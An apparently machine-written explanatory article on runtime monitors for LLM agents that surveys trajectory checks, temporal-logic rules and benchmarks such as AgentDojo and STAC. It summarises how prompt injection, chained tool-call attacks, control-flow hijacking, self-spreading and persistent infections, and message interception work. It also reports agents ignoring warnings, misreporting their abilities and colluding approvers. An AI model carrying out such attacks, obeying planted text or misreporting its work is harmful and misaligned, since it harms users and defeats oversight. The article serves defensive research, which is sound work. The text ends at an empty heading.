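# Trajectory checking and communication verification as runtime defences for LLM agent systems

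## What are interaction threats and runtime defences?

Runtime defences for LLM agents are checks that run while an agent works on a task. They examine the agent's actions so far and the messages other agents have sent it, and they can halt or correct a run that is going wrong. A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An *agent* is an LLM that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps, and those tools can send emails and move money.

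Suppose an assistant has access to someone's mailbox and bank account, and the user asks it to pay this month's electricity bill. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it issues a *tool call*, a request to run an outside function, in this case a search for the bill. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and returns the result. The model reads the bill, calls the payment function with an amount and an account number, and tells the user that the payment went through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool results until it returns a final answer.

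A *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run, and a *trace* is the recorded log of that sequence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, as do many engineers. The difference matters for a monitor because it reads the log, which can be incomplete. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions various controls can check, starts from the fact that a control can judge only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. Monitoring inside the operating system's kernel catches nearly every action of the agent's processes, but its records omit the content of those actions and include activity from unrelated programs. OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation describes a log that does include content, recording the inputs and outputs of model responses, tool calls and work handed to other agents, but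 only for steps that pass through the platform. Even a complete log of what the agent wrote does not prove what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but whether it did depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The same job can be split between two agents. One reads the mail, the other holds the bank login, and the first sends the second a message asking it to pay an invoice. The paying agent never sees the email, only the message. These agents form a *multi-agent system*, which is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory or delegated work. *Delegation* means that one agent hands another a task together with the authority to carry it out.

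A mailbox is full of text written by strangers, which exposes the assistant to *prompt injection*, where an agent wrongly treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. An injection succeeds if, for example, an email tells the assistant to send money to a new account and the assistant obeys. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. Many researchers use the term more widely, to include attacks by the user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls an injection direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when it arrives in third-party content. The bill-paying assistant's user is honest, so its main concern is indirect injection. Ma and colleagues place the trust boundary in that case between the agent and the data it reads.

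### Threats from inside, from outside and from interaction

In their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) sort threats by where they start. Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent itself. For example, the model may misread an amount, invent a fact, or lose track of an earlier step in a long task and pay the same bill twice. Exogenous threats run in one direction, from an outside attacker to the agent. Xu and colleagues count prompt injection among these, along with jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions), subtly altered images or text that cause misjudgements, and poisoned memory or training data.

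The last group, *interaction threats*, arises from an agent's continuing exchange with its environment, tools, users or other agents. An agent's actions change what it reads next, so a small error can grow even without an attacker. Suppose the mail agent misreads an account number, the paying agent reports success, and the mail agent then stores the wrong number as a confirmed supplier. Next month's payment also goes to the wrong account, which the agents' own records now list as confirmed. Xu and colleagues cite experiments on debates between agents in which some agents dropped a correct answer for a wrong one after reading their peers' answers, so that a group able to solve the problem agreed on the wrong solution. Their list also includes failed or manipulated tool calls, secret collusion, impersonation of a trusted agent, and malicious prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the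 next.

These groups overlap. Xu and colleagues classify prompt injection as an outside attack, yet they discuss deceptive pop-up windows and doctored tool descriptions under interaction, and a self-copying prompt belongs to both groups. They partly address this by adding a second layer of six underlying mechanisms, such as the build-up of errors over long tasks, and assigning each threat one main mechanism and up to two that amplify it. Chhabra and colleagues, who divide the field differently, also say that their categories are not mutually exclusive. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, but dividing threats by origin is still useful because it helps defenders decide where to put checks.

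Xu and colleagues describe three layers of defence. The interface layer filters what comes in, the core layer protects memory and restricts tools, and the runtime layer monitors and corrects the agent as it works. They call the mitigation of interaction threats "largely a runtime problem" because these failures build up as agents act and coordinate, and no single input contains them. The harmful sequence does not exist before the run begins, so filtering inputs beforehand cannot catch it.

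Xu and colleagues single out two remedies. *Trajectory checks* examine the sequence of actions. When the assistant is about to pay, such a check can trace the account number's *provenance*, such as whether it came from the user's saved payees or from an unknown sender's email that the assistant opened four steps earlier. *Communication verification* examines the messages between agents. The paying agent, or a component in front of it, confirms that the request came from the mail agent and that the invoice exists. Xu and colleagues want both remedies backed by core controls, meaning tight limits on what tools can do and protection for stored memory. Drawing mainly on papers from 2022 to 2025, they rate defences centred on the language model as well established, but work on interaction among several agents as still largely exploratory.

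### Observe, decide, intervene

A *runtime monitor* observes a running agent system and decides whether to raise an alarm or intervene. It collects events such as tool calls, tool results and messages, then checks them against a written rule or a record of past runs, or passes them to a *guard model*, which is a language model trained or prompted to classify whether another model's behaviour is safe. The monitor can intervene, for instance, by blocking a call, asking the user or sending the agent a correction.

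*AgentTether* (2026) presents a system with almost exactly this structure. Its steps, named Check, Decide and Inject, wrap around an agent without altering the model. Check detects drift from the task by converting the agent's current intent and current action into vectors and scoring the distance between them. The threshold is most sensitive for destructive actions and least sensitive for information gathering, and a language model confirms the high-risk candidates. Decide allows an intervention only when there is solid evidence, such as a loop or an unexpected destructive action, and Inject then delivers the correction.

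When a check runs affects what it can prevent. AgentTether checks at two points: after a tool has run but before the agent sees the result, and after the agent has written a response but before the harness accepts it. Checking the tool's result can stop the agent from acting on bad data, but it cannot stop a payment the tool has already made. The experiments in *StepGuard* (2026) run the guard model before the tool executes.

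One product need not perform all three steps. *guardscope* separates monitoring tools, which observe the agent from outside its process, from policy engines, which decide whether an action may execute. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, mildly criticises researchers for using "runtime monitoring" both for systems that observe and report and for systems that observe and intervene. Because the term is ambiguous, a buyer would need to ask which kind of system a product is.

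Several monitors can also watch the same run. In the design of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), they share one stream of events, and each receives the part it needs in its own format. The system then converts their verdicts to a common scale and combines them. One monitor can require an approval and a recent backup point before a repair action, while another checks where a report is going and what it contains. Any guarantee depends on the events each monitor receives, the monitor itself, the policy, and the harness faithfully carrying out the verdict.

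A check is also limited by when it runs. Dantas and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after execution. A check before execution can reject a whole plan, but only if the agent has one, and an assistant that decides its next step after reading each email does not. A check after execution helps auditors but cannot prevent harm. Checks during execution suit agents that plan as they go, but cannot verify actions the agent has yet to generate. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way of enforcing safety on agents, with the serious reservation that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

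### How this differs from training, testing and permissions

Training changes how a model tends to behave in every run, but it happens beforehand and does not inspect individual runs. It also transfers imperfectly from chat to agents. Xu and colleagues point to StruQ, a method that teaches a model to keep instructions and data separate. Its developers conceded that it does not work well for agents in multi-turn conversations.

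Testing before release examines whole runs, but not the one now under way, and model outputs vary between attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, so the company combines its tests with monitoring of live systems. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how engineers validate agent systems, likewise concludes that runtime checks fill a gap static testing cannot close once systems adapt in the field, but do not replace that testing. It also finds that most papers on monitoring describe a local safeguard without connecting it to requirements, simulations or audit evidence.

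In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should expect security failures as part of normal operation and monitor deployed agents the way corporate security teams already monitor office computers. They argue this partly because, in their view, the randomness of language models rules out formal guarantees. That holds for the model, but less clearly for the system around it. Software can block every payment above 500 euros, whatever the model does, provided every payment passes through the check.

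Permissions are the defence most closely related to runtime checks. An assistant without a payment tool cannot make a payment, even if a malicious email tells it to. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data and gives up the rest. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this lowered the attackers' success rate to 7.5%. It worked because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending. It fails when the agent cannot know its tools in advance, and also when the tools for the user's task are enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of their test cases. For example, an assistant that pays bills must have the payment tool, which is all an attacker needs. Preventing the theft then requires checking the particular payment, and a permission system that judges each call in context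 is effectively a runtime monitor.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of harmful or failed runs on which it raises an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs on which it does so. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because one that raises an alarm on every run has a 100% detection rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare harmful runs are.

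A detector's false alarm rate also depends on whether a study counts runs or steps. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 18 tool calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. If every alarm ends the run, the user loses about one harmless task in six. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a small classifier that scanned each tool result and aborted the run whenever it flagged an injection. It produced so many false alarms that the agent completed markedly fewer tasks.

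### The AgentDojo benchmark

Those experiments ran on AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues and used in many later studies of defences. It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal from the same workplace gives 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. According to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page, the US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British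 counterpart. The American version, *agentdojo inspect*, adds mass data theft and attacks through a computer terminal.

Fixed functions score each run by inspecting the simulated workplace afterwards, for example to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three measures: the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present; the share of security cases in which it solves the task correctly despite an attack and without harmful side effects; and the *attack success rate*, here the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A defence has to do well on all three, since an agent that refuses to open any email would avoid attacks contained in emails but fail the tasks that require reading them.

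The benchmark's standard attacks are fixed texts, and Ma and colleagues found that such tests often make defences look considerably stronger than they are against an attacker who adapts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) objects to the scoring and argues that evaluators should judge the whole trajectory, not only the final state. An assistant that tries to pay the thief but mistypes the account number leaves the bank balance unchanged, so it gets the same attack success rate as one that ignored the email.

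## Why do checks on single steps miss some failures?

A check on a single step judges one tool call or message by itself. For example, a limit of 500 euros per payment blocks a payment of 600 euros but allows twenty payments of 450 euros to the same new account, because each is under the limit and the check keeps no running total. A guard model that reads one call at a time would do little better, since the call for the twentieth payment contains no information about the other nineteen.

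### Harmless calls that add up to harm

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, presents a benchmark of 483 attacks on single agents. Each attack is a chain of two to six tool calls, and every call except the last must look harmless. In one chain, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive holds a copy, and finally to clear out all the old ZIP files. The agent then deletes the last copy of the document. Such requests are common, and a check would need information about the archive's contents to detect anything wrong with the final call.

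An automated pipeline, run mostly by GPT-4.1, produced the chains. One model plans a chain of calls that ends in one of ten kinds of failure. A second executes each call in a simulated environment and repairs those that do not work, so every chain in the benchmark can be carried out. A third writes innocent-sounding requests that would lead to the early calls. The agent under test receives these early steps as a ready-made conversation history, as if it had already made those calls itself. Another model then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call. The attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, so a filter that cleans incoming emails and web pages would find nothing.

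Across eight models, none newer than mid-2025, the average attack success rate was 80.0% after the first of those turns and 91.2% after the third. Magistral-Small had the lowest final rate, 77.8%, because it sometimes could not complete the task, though it rarely refused. The judge, also GPT-4.1, rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's requests as looking harmful.

Chaining accounts for only part of that success. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues tried a single request with the same goal and no invented history. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, a difference of about 22 percentage points. On real file and browser tools, where the attacker could not inspect the environment beforehand, success fell to 35.5% with chains and 12.5% without them, though that comparison covers only 32 tasks and one model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the model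 that planned the attacks belongs to the same family as the one that scored them. The 91% is closer to an upper limit for an attacker who knows the system well than to a typical rate.

Li and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before every tool call. The attack success rate on the first turn fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it was back at 86.7%. The agent had the complete history and usually still made the final call in the STAC attack chain. Separate monitors do better on replays of fixed chains.

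### Messages that pass through trusted agents

In a multi-agent system, the step that looks acceptable may be a message from another agent. Suppose one agent reads web pages but cannot run code, a second runs code but never goes online, and a coordinator passes work between them. An attacker plants text on a web page. The first agent includes the text in its report, the coordinator uses the report to decide what the task needs next, and the coding agent receives the resulting request from its usual coordinator. Researchers call this *control-flow hijacking* because the planted text determines which agent acts and what it does. The attack can succeed even when each agent, tested alone, resists prompt injection and refuses harmful requests.

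*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, uses this attack as its running example. Each step in it can pass its own check. The system permits the web page as input, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the coding agent is allowed to do what the coordinator asks. Someone can see the violation only by tracing the request back to the web page and noticing that a stranger's text now carries the coordinator's authority.

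Planted text can also spread from one agent to the next. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages telling the agent that read them to perform some action and repeat the instructions in its output, where the next agent would read them. They tested the attack on teams running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which agents saw either the full message history or only part of it. Limiting the history lowered the attack's success by about 20%, because one agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain, but the text still spread. Without the copying instruction, the text often failed to get past the second agent.

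In Lee and Tiwari's data-theft attack, each agent does only a small part of the work. One agent reads the infected document, another fetches personal records, and a third writes the code that sends the records out. In teams of more than three agents that shared the full history, the self-copying version of the attack did somewhat worse at theft than the plain one, probably because every agent had to reproduce the planted text as well as do its part of the theft. They also found that the stronger model, GPT-4o, ignored the planted text more often but carried out its instructions more accurately once infected.

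Their teams existed only for the experiment, whereas *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. On an isolated test network, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials across five models and spread up to five hops between agents. It writes itself into a configuration file that the agent loads at every start, so the infection outlasts the conversation that delivered it. A check that covers only current messages would miss an infection delivered in an earlier conversation.

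An attacker can also alter the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *agent-in-the-middle* attack. The paper's attacker, which is driven by a language model, intercepts and reads only the messages addressed to one agent. It replaces them with tailored instructions, which it adjusts as the conversation develops. It cannot interfere with the other agents, their tools or the rest of the traffic, and does not know how the team is organised. It still succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every setting and more than 70% in most.

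Differences in the attack's success rate between settings help explain why the other agents did not catch the manipulation. Adding an unwanted function to a program worked at least 73.1% of the time, likely because the program still did its original job and the other agents had little reason to object. Changing the answer to a multiple-choice question was easier to notice. On biology questions, it succeeded in 93.1% of cases when agents built with the AutoGen framework worked in a line, and in 43.9% when all of them could talk to one another. In a line, the last agent hears only from the agent the attacker has misled, so it has nothing to compare the answer with. Inspecting each agent's model, instructions and permissions would reveal no tampering in either arrangement.

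### Failures without an attacker

Teams of agents fail in similar ways when nobody is attacking them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 failure modes by closely analysing 150 traces with human experts. They then used a language model to label these failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The failure modes fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result.

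Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of the recorded failures. It includes drifting away from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting a conversation for no good reason (2.2%) and ignoring what another agent said (1.9%). Several of these are omissions. If an agent ignores another agent's warning, the warning is a good message and the reply may be too. A check that reads one message at a time cannot detect this failure, because the problem is that the reply doesn't take the warning into account.

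In one of their examples, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it used the email address without telling the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask why the login failed, and the two kept exchanging messages and failing to log in. Every attempt was a properly formed call to a tool the agent was allowed to use.

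A failed login produces an error message, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. Failures can also occur without a faulty part. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to older safety research in which accidents arose from interactions between controllers that were all working as designed.

Newer models still accept one another's factual claims without checking them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in which agents worked for different people or companies and could not see each other's files. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to test a colleague's factual claim. In one case, an agent whose browser tool was switched off reported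 that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Whole teams accepted false reports like this one, and no agent tried again.

Another agent, preparing an antitrust document, listed an expert report and a sales file as "not provided", when other agents it had never contacted held both. Anyone reading only the document would think the statement honest and even careful. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer could not tell this mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent held.

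Adding a reviewer may not solve the problem, because the review is another step that can go wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to agents investigating faults. Agents wrongly approved an incorrect result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. A wrong approval was therefore a sign of failure but far from proof of it. Discussion can also do harm. In case studies of teams estimating probabilities, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one team whose mutual criticism eliminated a correct minority view, and another whose later members turned weak evidence from earlier ones into a confident estimate.

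### How small errors accumulate

The more steps a run has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent would have to make errors at no more than about one step in a thousand. A reviewer who samples individual steps and finds 99% of them correct may therefore greatly overestimate how many runs are free of errors.

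Real errors often share a cause, so the 39% is not a forecast. An agent might misunderstand its task in 1% of runs, get all 50 steps wrong in those runs, and make no errors in the rest. Its error rate per step would still be 1%, but only 1% of its runs would contain any error. Errors that share a cause are concentrated in fewer runs, with more errors in each. The phone agent's failed logins came from one missing fact, so its next attempt did not have a 99% chance of success.

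An early error can also lead to later ones, as with the misread account number that the mail agent stored as a confirmed supplier. Xu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the way agents carry context forward and use tools over many steps. Agents correct some of their errors later, but a monitor that checks only one step cannot distinguish those errors from the ones the agent will build on.

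Voting is also less reliable when agents' errors share a cause. Suppose three agents review a payment and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three run the same model and are misled by the same invoices, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the two extra reviewers don't reduce errors. Yang and colleagues warn that a shared model, prompt or source can make a group's agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

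### Four roles of interaction

Some failures in a team of agents would also have happened with one agent, and a check on that agent can catch them. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. For three of them, the test is to remove the connection between the agents, run the task again, and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or vanishes. According to their audit of benchmarks, isolating the effect of interaction this way is still an open problem.

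An *inherited* failure is a single-agent failure that persists largely unchanged in a multi-agent system. For example, a malicious email might persuade the mail agent to forward private messages to a stranger. The mail agent would have done the same working alone, and the paying agent plays no part. A monitor on the mail agent therefore has all the information needed to detect the failure.

An *amplified* failure can occur with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting, more damaging or more widespread. Prompt Infection is an example when its goal is a scam or a false statement that one agent could produce. Comparing it with text that does not copy itself comes close to the proposed test, because this removes the means of spreading without changing the agents. The false report of having no web access shows that amplification doesn't require an attacker. The agent would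 have missed a few pages on its own, but in the team its mistake also discouraged all the others from looking. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interaction can raise or lower the odds of a failure. Another agent that does check can make a known failure rarer.

A failure *created by composition* appears only when agents or steps combine. In the control-flow hijack, the web reader cannot run code and the coding agent never reads the web, so the planted text can reach the privileged tool only through the handoff. The lost patent application is another example, because deleting old archives destroys the document only if someone has already deleted the original. STAC's overall results are more mixed, because a single request already reached the attacker's goal in 72.8% of the cases tested. In many of the cases tested, the chain is therefore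 better described as amplifying a weakness the agent already had.

Other failures involve a property that is defined only among several agents. Suppose a company requires two agents to approve every large payment independently. If the two secretly coordinate, their approvals are no longer independent, even if each comes with sensible reasons. Removing the connection can't test for this failure, because a single approver has no independence to lose. An evaluator has to keep both agents and change something else, for example by comparing a pair that colludes with a pair that does not.

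Group votes have the same problem. A classical result on fault-tolerant voting guarantees a sound outcome only while fewer than a third of the participants are malicious. With seven agents, the guarantee holds if two are malicious but not if three are, and a monitor that watches only one agent cannot detect whether that limit has been exceeded.

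## How can written rules check a sequence of actions?

A written rule states in advance what an agent may do, and ordinary software applies it while the agent runs. The same actions always get the same verdict, and clever wording in an email cannot change that verdict as it might with a guard model. The simplest rules check only the tool call the agent is about to make. A rule that covers a sequence also needs a record of earlier calls and a way to refer to it.

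### Rules on the pending call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob, the trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also respond by stopping the run, carrying out a preset action, or making the model reconsider its plan.

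In simulated household tasks, an agent without rules completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, while an agent with rules completed none. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks completed only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set. Their result shows that the rule language can express suitable rules, but it doesn't show that people writing rules would foresee hazards nobody has described.

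OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in cases outside the examples it was given. Some of these rules fitted the examples too closely, protecting the system files that appeared in them but missing similar files. For the household robot, o1 turned a warning about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule catches it, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on the tool's arguments, for instance that Slack messages may go only to the user. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model then revises the rules during the run, because when the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the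 tools it needs depend on the email's contents.

Attackers can also exploit revision, since a malicious email might cause the model to add a permission. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The new rules take effect without approval only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked.

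On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that test, to imitate a careless user, so the reduction came from the rules the model drafted, not from the approval step. When a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, but these attacks are the main problem for an assistant that has to make payments. A Progent rule can limit a payment to 500 euros or to a fixed list of accounts, but its conditions cannot refer to an earlier call. Earlier calls affect the verdict only if the language model has since rewritten the rules. AgentSpec's checks are small programs that can read the whole trajectory, so a programmer could write one that adds up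 the day's payments. But the rule language cannot express "before" or "within a day", so the programmer has to write that logic separately each time.

### Rules that refer to the past

Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about the order of events. It can express a bank assistant's rule about new payees in one line:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

The box □ means "at every step of the run", ∀p means "for every payee p", and ◆ means "at some point so far". So whenever the agent transfers money to p, p must already be a known payee. A payee becomes known when it appears as a recipient or sender in account data, such as a list of past transactions.

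*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with two runs in AgentDojo's simulated bank that contain the same three calls.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | A supplier's invoice | A planted instruction to pay a "March difference" |
| Get past transactions | The supplier's account appears | The same history appears |
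| Send money | To the supplier's account | To an account that appears only in the email |

The monitor checks the calls in each run in order. Reading the inbox adds no known payee, because the text of an email is not account data. The list of transactions then adds the supplier's account in both runs. At the third call, the monitor looks for the receiving account among the known payees and raises an alarm only in the attacked run, where the account is missing. A rule that looked only at the tool's name or the amount could not distinguish the two transfers.

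Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in *metric first-order temporal logic*. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to data such as payees, and "metric" means that it can set time limits, for example that consent to share a file lasts 24 hours. Their monitor, an existing program called MonPoly, can also count events within a moving window. One of their rules allows an agent to operate a device no more than twice in six hours. A rule of the same form would catch the twenty payments of 450 euros that are each under the limit on single payments. Someone has to choose the number and the window, unless the system learns them from earlier runs.

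Some policies depend on facts that the agent's history doesn't contain. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that issues refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The conversation may never mention the original method, so the paper's system, Agent-C, lets a rule query the shop's database. Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is writing it, and if the call would break a rule, it makes the model go back and write a different one.

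Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, where one policy is to identify customers before opening their orders. Agents running open-weight models complied with the policies 37.8% of the time without guardrails, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% largely follows from the design, since the agent cannot issue a call that breaks a rule, and it depends on how accurately the policy was translated into rules. A more informative result is that with GPT-5, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, so strict enforcement did not make the agent less useful on this benchmark.

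Designers of such systems also have to decide what counts as one step. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), only the agent's own actions count as steps, and a tool's result is added to the record of the call that produced it. "Next" in a rule then means the agent's next action, however many results arrive in between. Because a recorded run has a finite number of steps, the monitor in *VIGIL* (2026) can expand a rule about the whole run into one long logical condition on the recorded events. It then passes that condition to an SMT solver.

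In the control-flow hijack described earlier, a stranger's text reaches the coding agent through several handoffs. A rule in metric first-order temporal logic could spell out a chain of three handoffs, but no single formula in this logic covers chains of every length. The rule language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) allows recursive rules, which can trace an event back through any number of earlier events, including those of other agents. A defender could use such a language to forbid running code whenever the request traces back to an untrusted web page.

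### What a runtime rule can enforce in principle

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved a limit that applies to all these systems when their only response is to stop the run. Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. They can enforce a policy only if it is a *safety property*, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Three conditions must hold:

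- The steps of a run are enough to determine whether that run complies, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.

The payee rule meets all three. A transfer to an unknown payee breaks it at a definite step, and finding the payee in the account data afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

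A guarantee that something good will eventually happen is not a safety property. Suppose a policy requires a seller to deliver a service after the customer pays. The seller might always deliver later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. The monitor can block every action other than delivery once the customer has paid, but the seller can then stop acting altogether. Likewise, a monitor can refuse to let an agent end its run before sending a receipt, but it cannot make the agent send one.

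The result also means that a monitor cannot control information flow exactly. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids all messages after the program has read a file. The monitor needs only two states for this, "no file read yet" and "file read", but it also blocks harmless messages.

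A monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a rule that no user will wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that a monitor limited to stopping the program cannot. Agent monitors often have these abilities, for example when they replace a blocked call with an error message.

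Schneider's monitors also need complete input and protection from tampering. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few reusable rules worked on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They converted the tool calls in recorded AgentDojo trajectories and all 483 STAC attack chains into typed events, then replayed those events through a monitor without running an agent. The STAC replay included the final harmful call of each chain.

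Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing settings or operating a device

The software used keywords in the tools' names to sort calls into these types and to recognise approvals. In one STAC chain, the agent exports data with no approval in the log, and the monitor raises an alarm. In another, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the record. The deletion is the harmful step, but the monitor raises no alarm because it counts the preceding call as an approval.

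The rules flagged the harmful step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). Three other monitors (MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and an independently developed monitor) flagged the same number as the researchers' own program, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. Almost all of the other 136 chains ended in actions outside the five types, such as editing a calendar. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

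In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs. The rules raised an alarm on 1,354 of these successful attacks (70.1%), but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this imprecise can help select runs for a person to review, but should not block calls automatically.

These AgentDojo figures measure how the rules perform on recorded runs of GPT-4o, not how often current models are fooled. Across recorded runs of 22 models, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. A replay also cannot show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked its call.

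The temporal part of the rules contributed nothing to the AgentDojo result. The logs contain no approvals, so every action of a risky type triggered an alarm, and a list of keywords would have produced the same results. In the simulated bank, where legitimate tasks also move money, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but raised alarms on 19 of 24 harmless runs. On the travel tasks, they caught only 16.5% of attacks and raised false alarms on 11.1% of harmless runs.

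Sorting calls by keyword can also misclassify them. The first version of the software looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "invite_user_to_slack" contains those letters, the software treated 595 calls to it in the Slack tasks as approvals, which suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this and a similar error with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

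Rules about actions work poorly when the harm is in the text. Kekatos and colleagues also tested the rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involve bad advice or leaked private information, which cannot be detected from a list of action types.

### What the history adds

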